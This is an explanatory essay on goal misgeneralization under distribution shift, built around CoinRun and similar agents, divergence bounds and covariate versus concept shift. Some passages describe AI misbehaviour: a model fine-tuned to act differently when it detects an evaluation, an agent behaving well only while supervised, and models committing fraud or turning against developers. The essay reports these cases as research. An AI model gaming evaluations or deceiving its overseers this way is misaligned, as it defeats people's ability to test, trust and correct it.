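# Which Kinds of Novelty Matter for Whether a Model Keeps Its Intended Goal

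## Goals, training data and how a model can lose its goal

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. Its designers choose a measure of success and a set of situations, and an automatic procedure called training gradually changes the numbers until the model scores well on that measure in those situations. The designers do not write out what the model should do in each case.

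In training by example, people supply inputs with their correct outputs, such as photographs labelled with the name of the animal in each, and the procedure makes the correct outputs more probable. Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, uses no list of correct answers. The model controls an agent, a program that acts in an environment one step at a time. *Network Randomization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual scheme. At each step the agent receives the state of the environment (in a video game, the picture on the screen), chooses an action and gets back a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its action from what it receives. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of all later rewards, with the reward *k* steps ahead multiplied by γ^*k* for some γ between 0 and 1, so that distant rewards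 count for less.

The training distribution is the range of situations a model trains on and how often each occurs. Distribution shift is any difference between those situations and the ones the model encounters in use. In the 2026 research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Benjamin Plaut argues that broader training cannot eliminate distribution shift, because the world keeps changing and may produce situations that were impossible when the model was trained.

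Under distribution shift, a model may stop acting competently, for example by getting stuck or acting incoherently. This is a capability failure. In goal misgeneralization, the model still acts competently but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in one agent, whose task was to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next. In training, the agent shared the space with an "expert" program that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow the expert. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a program that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that program around the course, past all the obstacles, and kept collecting penalties, even though its input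 included the rewards it was getting. It ended with a reward well below zero, while an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends such an episode with 0 or 1.

### The CoinRun experiment

The standard example of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game that Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are fixed and moving obstacles, and hitting any of them kills the character. The level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. The agent receives a fixed reward for collecting the coin and nothing for anything else. A program generates the levels, so their number is practically unlimited and an agent gains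 little by memorising particular routes.

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) used this game to test what goal an agent learns. (The revised version of 2022, with Langosco as first author, adopted the name "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues.) The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin in its usual place. According to Plaut, an agent trained this way ends up collecting the coin roughly 95 per cent of the time, so an observer would conclude that it had learned to get the coin.

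The researchers then put the agent into levels where the coin was in a random but reachable place. The agent still jumped over the pits and dodged the enemies, but it mostly ran past the coin to the end of the level. It picked up the coin only when the coin was in its path.

That last claim needs support, because the score counts a coin collected by accident the same as one collected on purpose. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A crude policy that had learned nothing, and switched at random between three ways of moving right, got it in 55.50 per cent, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it kept its goal. The 3.63-point difference plausibly comes from the trained agent's skill in avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one recorded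 level, the agent jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

The agent may not have learned even the goal of reaching the end of the level. When Koch and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times and kept going right, through the wall, every time. They also examined the critic, a second output of the same network, which estimates future reward and guides learning but does not choose actions. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was far higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the character touched the wall. The policy therefore behaved as if the aim were to move right, while the critic gave the highest value to being at the wall. Neither responded to the coin, although it had been the only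 source of reward for 200 million steps.

The same researchers built three further cases. In one maze, they trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. In a second maze, the target was a yellow gem at a random spot, so the agent could not succeed by learning a fixed location. When tested with a yellow star and a red gem, the agent almost always went to the star, following colour over shape. Whether this counts as a mistake depends on what the designers wanted, and the agent could not have learned from its training that they wanted gems.

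In the remaining case, keys and chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each opening uses up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so gathering the scarce keys led to more reward. The test had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still collected every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. The row of keys on the screen that showed its inventory sometimes distracted it too. This failure occurred even though gathering keys was only a good stand-in for opening chests in training, not a perfect one like going right to get the coin in CoinRun.

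In all of these experiments the reward was correct. In CoinRun, the designers wanted the agent to collect coins and rewarded it for doing so. Goal misgeneralization therefore differs from the more familiar problem of a badly chosen reward, where a model scores highly on the reward but still does something nobody wanted. In the changed levels, the CoinRun agent scored poorly on the same reward it was trained with.

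### What "goal" means here

Saying that an agent is "going for" the wall is shorthand. Koch and colleagues use what philosophers call the intentional stance, under which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict what it will do. An agent that acts at random has no goal in this sense. A goal such as "do whatever this policy does" does not count either, because it fits every possible behaviour and so predicts nothing. Shah and colleagues take a similar view, and state that a model can have a goal without representing it internally or wanting to reach it.

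The intended goal is what the designers want the model to pursue, both in training and in new situations. A proxy goal is a different goal that leads to the same or nearly the same behaviour in training. Armstrong and colleagues write *R* for the intended reward and *R′* for the proxy reward. An agent misgeneralizes if its policy roughly matches the best policies for both *R* and *R′* in the training environments, but only the best policy for *R′* in the test environments. In CoinRun, *R* is given for reaching the coin and *R′* for reaching the right-hand end of the level. When the coin is at that end, the agent receives both rewards together. A level with the coin in the middle is a distinguishing situation, one in which the intended goal and the proxy goal require different behaviour.

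The definitions in use differ somewhat on borderline cases. Koch and colleagues' revised definition requires that the policy earn low reward and that its movements look more like those of a goal-seeker than those of a simple device with fixed responses to whatever is in front of it. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that routes leading reliably to the wrong square were goal-seeking, and about 0.07 for the routes of a policy that moved at random whenever it was off its memorised path. It separates the two kinds of failure cleanly but quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that the definition does not formally define "low reward".

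Shah and colleagues also require that the model still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little further tuning. Otherwise, they class the failure as one of capability. The CoinRun agent seems to meet this condition easily, since an agent that can cross a whole level can reach a coin halfway along it. In other cases, capability has to be tested. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek and colleagues, 2025) did this for a later version of the cheese maze by awarding a point when the agent reached the corner, a reward never used in training. Scores on this proxy rose as scores on the true goal fell, which suggests that agents that missed the cheese were still able to reach the corner.

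Plaut gives the main reason for focusing on behaviour, which is that people ultimately care about what an agent does. Suppose that designers want an agent to make as many paperclips as possible within certain legal and ethical limits, but the agent has learned only the part about paperclips. If it never gets an opportunity to break the law, it acts exactly as they wish. It might also behave well under supervision as a strategy, and stop once the supervision ends. Calling such an agent misaligned while it is behaving well requires an appeal to its "true internal goal", which nobody can observe directly and which may not be a coherent concept. Plaut argues that a wrong goal matters because it predicts wrong behaviour later. The question then becomes whether good behaviour carries over to other situations, which experiments can address. Plaut still sees a significant difference between an agent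 that tries to be safe and fails and one that does not try.

One objection to this is that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a good goal from a merely convenient one. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, defines two hypotheses about a model's goal as equivalent under a test if they predict exactly the same distribution of results. Every test is finite, so if the model can also react to signs that it is being tested, a pass shows only that the true hypothesis belongs to a class of hypotheses that are equivalent under that test. Santos-Grueiro demonstrated this by fine-tuning a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply fully when the prompt openly announced an evaluation and to behave differently when the prompt only implied one. Because the behaviour was trained in deliberately, the demonstration shows that such models can exist but is little evidence of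 how common they are. The assumption that models can recognise tests is realistic, however. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, note that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical paper, raises the related worry that behavioural tests, though indispensable, leave open whether good behaviour rests on reasons that would still hold if the surface details of a situation changed.

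The objection seems to count more against hasty inference from behaviour than against defining goals by behaviour. A behavioural definition can cover every situation the model might meet, but the evidence covers only the situations someone has tried. The same gap appears in CoinRun, where the agent cannot recognise a test. A 95 per cent success rate with the coin at the end of the level fits "get the coin" and "go right" equally well, and researchers needed levels that separated the two to find out which description was correct. If two goals led to the same behaviour in every possible situation, there would seem to be no practical reason to distinguish them.

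### Two changes to one game

Consider an agent that has learned CoinRun in the usual way, and two changes one could make to its levels.

Giving the levels a background the agent has never seen can greatly lower its success rate. This changes much of the picture but leaves the coin, the obstacles and the rules the same. Lee and colleagues trained agents on a single CoinRun level for 100 million time steps and then changed only the style of the background, and success fell from 100 to 34.6 per cent. In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in a platform game they built, where they could vary the appearance and hold everything else fixed. Across ten pairs of old and new backgrounds, the success rate dropped from 0.90 to 0.42 on average.

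The average combines very different results. Agents trained against plain black lost more than 90 per cent of their success when the background became coloured, noisy or photographic, while agents trained with three background images lost none when shown another image. Where success collapsed, the agents did not move towards a different target. Against visual noise they covered 73 per cent less ground than before, which is a capability failure.

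The other change moves the coin and keeps the scenery the same. Only the pixels at the coin's old and new positions differ. Plaut describes this as a small yellow object changing its location, and suspects that the shift is subtler than those normally studied in research on detecting unusual inputs. Yet this is the change that leaves the agent's skills intact and sends it to the wrong place.

So the change that looks enormous either does no harm or leaves an agent that can barely play, while the change that is hard to spot leaves an agent that plays well but pursues the wrong goal. There are four main answers to the question of which feature of a new situation decides whether a model keeps its intended goal.

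The simplest answer appeals to statistical distance, a number for how much two distributions differ. The further a new situation lies from the training data, the less reason there is to expect anything the model learned, including its goal, to carry over. A second answer looks at what has changed in the process that produced the data. For instance, *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates changes in an agent's starting state, in how the environment responds to its actions, in the reward and in what it observes. According to a third answer, underdetermination, the problem starts in training, because the training signal was compatible with two or more goals. The new situation is just the first in which those goals call for different behaviour. The last answer focuses on the learner, whose inductive biases (its tendency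 to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well) and training history determine which of those goals it ends up with, as when the maze agent followed colour and not shape.

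## The case for statistical distance

A model's designers rarely know before release which proxy goals it may have learned. In CoinRun, "go right" seems an obvious rival to "get the coin" mostly in hindsight. Measuring statistical distance does not require anyone to think of the rival. A program can compare a sample of inputs from training with a sample from use, and neither sample needs labels. Learning theory then connects this distance to the number of mistakes a model can make in use.

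### Total variation distance

The simplest measure of statistical distance is total variation distance. An event is any set of situations, such as "all levels with snow in the background". The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no situations in common.

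Suppose a game draws its backgrounds at random. In training, 50 per cent of levels have a forest, 30 per cent a desert and 20 per cent snow. In use, 20 per cent have a forest, 30 per cent a desert and 50 per cent snow. The probability of snow rises by 0.3 and that of forest falls by 0.3. No combination of the three backgrounds changes by more than that, so the statistical distance is 0.3. For a finite list of situations, half the sum of the absolute differences gives the same result, here (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3.

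Statistical distance limits how much the probability of any event can change, including the event that a model makes a mistake. If a model errs in 5 per cent of training situations, the distance between training and use is 0.3, and the correct response to each situation stays the same, then the model will err in at most 35 per cent of situations in use. This bound holds for any model and any task, whatever the model has learned to pursue. If the correct responses also change, the bound needs another term for that change, which *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) keeps separate from the distance between the inputs.

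*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) describes two drawbacks of the measure. First, nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Two samples of photographs will normally have no photograph in common, even if they come from the same source, so a naive estimate would put them at the maximum distance. Second, the measure is too strict, because it takes the maximum over every possible event, including sets of situations that no realistic model would get wrong together.

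Total variation distance also has a problem for questions about goals, because it cannot distinguish a new background from a moved coin. The distance is 1 if every level in deployment has a background that never occurred in training, and it is also 1 if every level has the coin moved from its usual place. The measure ignores how similar two situations look and what a model might do in them.

### A bound based on disagreement

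Ben-David and colleagues replaced the set of all events with a smaller one. They considered models that answer a yes-or-no question, such as a spam filter trained on existing users' email and applied to a new user's. They call the training data the source and the new data the target. A hypothesis is any rule for answering the question that training could produce.

Take two hypotheses and find the share of source inputs on which they give different answers, then the share of target inputs on which they do. The divergence between source and target is twice the largest gap between these two shares, over all pairs of hypotheses. Ben-David and colleagues proved that, for every hypothesis,

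target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The source error is the share of mistakes on the training side. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single hypothesis achieves. When the divergence is estimated from samples, the theorem adds a margin for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow.

Suppose the spam filter misclassifies 5 per cent of the existing users' messages. Of all the pairs of rules the filter could have learned, the pair whose rate of disagreement changes most between the two sets of messages disagrees on 4 per cent of the old messages and 16 per cent of the new user's. The divergence is twice that difference of 0.12, or 0.24, and the bound uses half the divergence, which is 0.12. The best single rule gets 2 per cent of the old messages and 3 per cent of the new ones wrong, so λ is 0.05. The filter's error on the new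 user's email is then at most 0.05 + 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.22.

The proof compares the filter with the best single rule, *h\**. The filter can be wrong about a new message only if *h\** is wrong about it or the two disagree. On the old messages, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their source errors. On the new messages, that rate can be higher by at most half the divergence. Adding these up gives the three terms.

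The result is an upper limit on the filter's error rate. If the pair in the example disagreed on 94 per cent of the new messages, the limit would rise to 1.00, which every filter satisfies, including one that makes almost no mistakes. A small divergence together with a small λ is therefore good evidence that a model will keep working, but a large divergence removes the guarantee without showing that the model will fail.

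Ben-David and colleagues tested the approach on Amazon reviews of five kinds of product, where the task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones. To estimate the distance between two kinds of product, they trained a simple linear classifier to tell unlabelled reviews of one from reviews of the other. If the classifier gets a share *e* of the reviews wrong, the estimated distance is 2 × (1 − 2*e*), which is 0 when it does no better than chance and 2 when it is always right. With clothing reviews as the target, training data from more distant products led to more errors. But the distances were useless for predicting the error rate itself, because for books and DVDs the distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of random guessing. The setting was also favourable, because reviewers praise different kinds of product in much the same words, which made λ small enough to ignore.

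In general, nobody can check λ without labelled data from the target, and with enough of that data there would be little need for the bound. In goal misgeneralization, λ is plausibly small. In CoinRun, for example, a policy that pursued the coin would do well in both the ordinary levels and the changed ones. The trained agent's error in the ordinary levels is also small, so if the bound applies to such a case, nearly all the error it allows in the changed levels comes from the divergence.

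The divergence also measures disagreement between pairs of rules, which is already part of the idea of underdetermination. In a yes-or-no version of CoinRun, a model might look at a picture of the game and answer whether the character should keep going right. "Get the coin" and "go right" give the same answer in every training picture. If they give different answers in 40 per cent of the pictures from the changed levels, half the divergence is at least 0.40, even though no one has told the program about these two rules. New scenery does not make these two rules disagree. Total variation distance does not involve rules, so it has no such connection to what training left open.

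The advantage shrinks as models become more flexible. A large neural network could also learn rules that depend on the background, and pairs of those rules would start to disagree when the background changes. As the class of rules expands towards every possible rule, the divergence approaches twice the total variation distance, and both CoinRun changes again measure as maximal.

Later work has tried to restrict the comparison to rules that fit the training data well. *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation* (2020) points out that taking the maximum over the whole class overestimates the danger because it includes bad hypotheses, so the paper considers only hypotheses with low source error. *Discrepancy-Based Active Learning for Domain Adaptation* (2021) similarly considers only hypotheses whose error on the labelled data is below a chosen limit. The resulting measure is how much the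 rules that training could not exclude differ in the new situations. This is still a distance, but it incorporates most of the rival theory.

*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) turns this into a practical test. The method builds a rival answer automatically by training a second model, the critic, to agree with the model under examination on training inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on unlabelled new inputs. The limit on the target error is the model's source error, plus the critic's disagreement with the model on the new inputs, minus its disagreement on the old ones, again with a margin for sampling.

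The "almost" in the title refers to the assumption that the correct answers differ from the model's no more than the critic's do. Rosenfeld and Garg defend it by arguing that the correct answers, unlike the critic's, were not picked to make the model look bad. The assumption also depends on having a strong critic. Training a critic means optimising a convenient substitute for disagreement, and *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) stresses that the accuracy of the limit depends critically on how well this step estimates the true maximum. If the search misses the worst rival, the limit can be too low. The method also requires a sample of the new inputs, so it cannot assess situations nobody has yet encountered.

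### When a large shift does no harm

A model can tolerate an extreme shift under some conditions. In covariate shift, the frequency of inputs changes but the correct response to each stays the same. A natural remedy is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the new situations, and the standard weight is the input's probability density in the new distribution divided by its density in training.

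*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows when this weighting is better than ordinary maximum likelihood, which counts every example equally and chooses the parameters that make the observed responses most probable. With unlimited data, the weights are the best choice if the model is misspecified, which means that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation between inputs and responses. If the model is correctly specified, equal weights are best.

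For example, when a straight line is fitted to data, the location of the training data matters if the true relation is a curve, because a line that fits one end of the curve will be wrong at the other. If the true relation is a straight line, data from either end lead to the same line, though with varying precision.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended this to limited amounts of data. They proved that, for correctly specified models, no algorithm has a better worst-case error than ordinary maximum likelihood on the training data alone, apart from a constant factor. The error in excess of the unavoidable part is of the order of

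Tr(*I*_T *I*_S⁻¹) / *n*

where *n* is the number of training examples and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The matrix *I*_S describes how precisely the training inputs determine each parameter, and *I*_T describes how much an error in each parameter costs in the new situations. A shift is harmful, on this account, if it puts weight on parameters that the training data determined poorly.

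In one of their examples, the response depends linearly on *d* features, plus noise. In training, the features follow a bell curve centred on zero with a spread of one. In use, the centre has moved by a distance *a* and the spread is *s*, so the trace is *a*² + *s*²*d*. With ten features and an unchanged spread, the trace is 10 if the centre stays at zero and 110 if it moves by 10, so the model needs about eleven times as many training examples to reach the same accuracy after the move. The total variation distance between the training distribution and the moved one is above 0.999999, where the maximum is 1, but adding more of the old data can still make the excess error as small as one likes.

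The conditions are demanding. The correct responses must not change, and the model must be able to represent the true relation. There must also be enough training data and good "curvature" around the true parameters (Feng and Tian, 2024, *Lecture 3*), meaning that moving away from them noticeably worsens the fit to that data.

CoinRun fails the last condition. The equivalent in the linear example would be two features, one for the position of the coin and one for the right-hand end of the level, that always have the same value in training. The data then determine only the sum of their coefficients, so putting all the weight on the coin, all of it on the end of the level, or half on each fits equally well. The matrix *I*_S has no inverse, so the guarantee of Ge and colleagues does not apply, and adding more levels of the same kind would not change this.

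Reweighting the training data would not help either. If a kind of situation had zero probability in training, its weight is infinite, and Feng and Tian note that there is in general no fix for this. For example, if every training level has the coin at the end, no weighting of those levels can replace a level with the coin in the middle.

Ge and colleagues argue that their setting is increasingly realistic because modern models have so many parameters that they can approximate almost any relation. They seem right about representation. But a model that can represent more relations can usually also fit the same training data in more ways, so the flexibility that helps it represent the correct relation tends to make it harder for the data to single that relation out.

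### Unfamiliarity as a warning

The practical argument for paying attention to distance does not depend on a precise bound. Plaut observes that people would presumably not have deployed a system that did bad things in training, so if it does bad things after deployment, the likely cause is some difference between the two settings. A hospital's pneumonia detector that did worse on other hospitals' X-rays fits this pattern, as does a self-driving car that failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. Plaut also counts jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a language model's refusals, as an adversarial kind of distribution shift.

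He admits exceptions. Some faults were present in training, but testers either missed them because they were rare or judged them acceptable. Harm may also come from interactions between agents that each behave safely alone, and privacy problems have little to do with distribution shift.

Plaut argues that designers can't instead rely on training a system that always generalizes correctly. In Plaut's example, a robot learns to make coffee on a counter holding only mugs and ingredients, but is then used on a counter that also has a vase. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and all three are compatible with the robot's training, so the robot can't work out which is right, however capable it is. Constant supervision would settle such cases, but there would be too few people to watch every system, and they might react too slowly. A second AI system acting as supervisor could also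 misgeneralize.

Plaut concludes that agents should learn to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar or when they are uncertain, and then ask for help, doing nothing or something known to be safe until the help arrives. (Later sections take up how well detectors of unusual inputs work and which algorithms for asking come with guarantees.)

This is probably the best version of the case for distance, because it treats novelty as a warning of the failure, not its cause. In the vase example, the cause is that training left a question open. Novelty can warn of this even if nobody ever considered rules about vases. The drawback is that a mug in a new colour is also unfamiliar, so it can trigger a false alarm. Plaut's real-world cases also give limited support where goals are concerned, because the X-ray model and the car failed to recognise something, which is a failure of capability.

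### Whether shift narrows anything down

Few researchers dispute that distribution shift matters. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, counts learning under it among the primary challenges in keeping models to human intentions. AI safety researcher Richard Ngo raised the sharper objection that the concept covers too much, in a reply to researcher Daniel Dewey's post *My understanding of the alignment problem*.

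Dewey was concerned specifically with "high-level" shift, which changes some feature of the wider situation but leaves the basic workings of a domain as they were, including the patterns that let a model predict the consequences of its actions. The model can therefore remain competent while its behaviour departs arbitrarily far from what its designers intended. His examples include a model that starts committing fraud once it can get away with it and one that keeps maximising a company's profit and growth through a national emergency.

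Ngo answered that this missed the core of the worry. A model might stay in one environment and become more intelligent during training, until it realises that it could turn against its developers. In their ancestral environment, humans acquired the skills and goals that make them dangerous to other species. They then changed their surroundings themselves, so the distribution shift was a consequence of the underlying problem. Ngo added that everything in the real world undergoes distribution shift all the time, so the concept rules out little.

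Dewey thought that both cases fitted his scheme. If a model becomes more capable and finds new harmful behaviour, either its trainers cannot recognise the behaviour as harmful, which he treats as a separate problem, or training never visited the situations in which it occurs. Even if an earlier version behaved well in those situations, that is no reason to expect the current version to do so. In the human case, the distribution clearly did shift, regardless of who shifted it. An imaginary trainer of humans could have tried to certify their conduct in advance or kept them in a setting where the broad range of situations stayed the same.

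Ngo replied that this definition makes any catastrophe a problem of distribution shift, because the agent caused no catastrophes in training. He thought distribution shift was an uninteresting way to describe disasters, though he did not deny that shifts occur on the way to them. He compared it to explaining the danger humans pose by the fact that some of them now live in different places from where they evolved, an analogy he himself called unfair.

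Ngo seems to be right about explanation. Dewey's account is informative because the word "high-level" specifies the kind of change, rather than its size. Plaut's opening argument is more open to criticism, since "the system behaved well in training and badly later, so something must have differed" is close to true by definition. The record up to 2023 also supported Ngo's view. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found that distribution shift was very widely documented and took this as a reason to expect goal misgeneralization, but judged the actual evidence for goal misgeneralization weak.

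An alarm, however, such as a smoke detector, can be useful without explaining what it detects, provided that it stays silent most of the time. Suppose that nine in ten situations a model meets in use differ detectably from its training, and that it pursues a wrong goal in one situation in a thousand, always an unfamiliar one. Learning that a situation is unfamiliar then raises the probability of a wrong goal only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 900. A graded measure of distance could do much better, but only if wrong goals are concentrated where the distance is large, and the two changes to CoinRun give little reason to expect that.

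## Covariate shift, concept shift and spurious correlation

A distance between two distributions is a single number, and it leaves out what has changed. The view that the kind of change matters more than its size starts by splitting the distribution into parts. Write *x* for an input and *y* for the correct response. The joint distribution *p*(*x*, *y*) gives the probability of each pair, and it factors into

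*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*)

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of the input and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of the response given that input. Covariate shift is a change in *p*(*x*) while *p*(*y* | *x*) stays the same. ("Covariate" is the statisticians' word for an input variable.) Concept shift is a change in *p*(*y* | *x*). A narrower definition, which Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, takes over from earlier work, also holds fixed either *p*(*x*) or the overall frequency of each response.

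The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then tested on cartoons. The pictures look very different, but a cartoon cat is still a cat. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates concept shift with a model that predicts whether a household receives food stamps. American states have different eligibility rules, so households with the same recorded details can qualify in one state but not in another. A model trained in one state would make mistakes in another even if the households in both were alike.

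*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives an extreme case, a yes-or-no task in which every probability *p* of a "yes" becomes 1 − *p*. The inputs don't change, so any distance computed from inputs alone is zero. Yet the better a model has learned the old task, the worse it does on the new one. By contrast, the bell curve in the previous section moved by almost the maximum total variation distance, and more of the old data was enough to cope with it. These cases are a good argument that the size of a shift alone is a poor guide to how much harm it does.

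Covariate shift and concept shift also call for different remedies. Under covariate shift the old answers are still right, so designers can reweight the old examples or collect more. Under concept shift some of the old answers are wrong, so designers need fresh ones from the new setting. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) notes that in such cases the old data may reveal little about the new distribution. It adds that input shifts dominate in computer vision because people label pictures consistently, while tabular data often has changes in *p*(*y* | *x*) because the tables leave out relevant variables.

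A real shift can fall into more than one class. Reddy and colleagues consider a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that influences both the inputs and the response. If its distribution changes, *p*(*x*), *p*(*y*) and *p*(*y* | *x*) can all change at once.

### What can change for an agent

An agent's experience has more parts than an input and a response. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* factors one step of it, with state *s*, observation *o*, action *a*, next state *s′* and reward *r*, as

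*p*(*s*) × *p*(*o* | *s*) × *p*(*a* | *s*, *o*) × *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × *p*(*r* | *s*, *a*, *s′*)

The first factor matters only at the start of an episode, since later states follow from earlier ones. A shift can therefore affect the starting states, what the agent observes in a given state, how its policy runs (rounding the network's numbers can change the agent's actions), how the environment responds, or how the environment assigns rewards.

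One of the paper's examples shows why it helps to distinguish these. Suppose an agent begins 70 per cent of its episodes on the left and 30 per cent on the right, and its camera shows the correct side. Then the proportions swap, and the camera starts flipping its picture left to right. The camera still shows "left" 70 per cent of the time, so anyone comparing the images before and after would find no difference, although two of the five components have changed.

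The researchers also tested each component separately, on a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and one target. They trained agents with three standard algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO), changed one component after episode 250 and let the agents keep learning until episode 400. The table gives the average success rate over five runs for the 50 episodes before the change and the 150 after it.

| Condition | DQN | A2C | PPO |
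|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Agent starts on the right side instead of the bottom | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Agent's view shifted by one cell in both directions | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Obstacles move one cell at every step | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Smaller rewards and penalties, costlier steps | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Rounded numbers when choosing actions | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

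The most damaging change depended on the algorithm. The shifted view more than halved DQN's success but hardly affected PPO, which was still improving. Moving obstacles hurt PPO more than DQN. Results also varied widely between runs.

The experiment supports the paper's conclusion that robustness to one kind of change is no evidence of robustness to another. It cannot show that the kind of change matters more than its size, because there is no common scale for comparing a view shifted by one cell with an obstacle that moves by one cell. The experiment also gave the agents no rival goal to pursue, so a lower success rate is not evidence that an agent's goal changed.

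Changes to a single component can differ just as much. The paper re-analyses results from RL-ViGen, an earlier benchmark that includes a driving simulator, and counts both new weather and new road layouts as changes in the starting state. An agent trained on highways with a method called SVEA scored about 8 per cent higher than in training under mildly different weather. On roads with roundabouts, narrow lanes and tunnels, it lost about 96 per cent of its score. (The percentages are approximate, because the researchers read the training scores off published graphs.)

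### Two labels for the same coin

CoinRun presents a worse difficulty, because the same change can have either label. If we describe the game by its full state, including the positions of the character, the obstacles and the coin, then moving the coin is covariate shift. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives the reward as 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. Moving the coin doesn't change this rule, only the levels in which the agent starts.

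The game can also be described by one variable, whether the character has reached the right-hand end. In training, a character that gets there has almost certainly received the reward. A level ends as soon as the character touches the coin, so in the changed levels a character that reaches the end has usually gone past the coin and missed the reward. The probability of reward given "reached the right end" drops from about 1 to about 0, which is concept shift.

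Both descriptions are accurate. Tasche shows that this can happen whenever a description leaves something out. In his example, the input is a single measurement, and recording only whether it exceeds a threshold turns covariate shift into a change in *p*(*y* | *x*). *Hidden Covariate Shift* (2019) covers the opposite case, where *p*(*y* | *x*) changes but some function of the inputs keeps a stable relation to the response. Someone who found that function could treat the problem as covariate shift.

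Tasche also proves when a description can safely leave information out. If nothing in the new distribution had zero probability in training, a shorter description preserves covariate shift exactly when it keeps everything in the full description that helped predict the response in training. "Reached the right end" meets this condition in CoinRun, because the coin's position never varied in training and so added nothing to the prediction. A designer who checked only the training data would find no reason to keep track of the coin. But Tasche's assumption fails, because levels with the coin in the middle had zero probability in training.

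The choice of description also determines whether a new background and a moved coin count as the same kind of shift. Under the full-state description, both are covariate shift, and in the 2026 taxonomy both are changes in the starting state. A change irrelevant to the goal therefore gets the same label as one that sends the agent to the wrong place. The one-variable description separates them, because new scenery does not affect whether a character at the right-hand end has the reward. But that description is the proxy goal, so only someone who already suspected that the agent had learned to go right would choose it.

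### Waterbirds

Reaching the right-hand end is an example of a spurious correlation, a feature that is correlated with the right answer in training but does not make it right. Much of the research on this problem uses image classifiers, which don't have goals in the sense that the CoinRun agent does, but the problem has the same structure. The best-known benchmark is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of places (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In training, waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land.

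Bird type and background define four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. A group this small hardly affects average accuracy, so the researchers also reported worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever group the model does worst. With ordinary training, a large image network reached 97.0 per cent on average and 63.7 per cent in the worst group.

The simplest remedy is to show the model images from all four groups equally often. This raised worst-group accuracy to 88.0 per cent and lowered the average to 95.1. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of error, over all examples. The researchers' own method, group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), instead minimises the loss of the group that currently has the highest loss, by continually increasing the weight of groups on which the model does badly. Its accuracy was 91.4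 per cent in the worst group and 93.5 on average.

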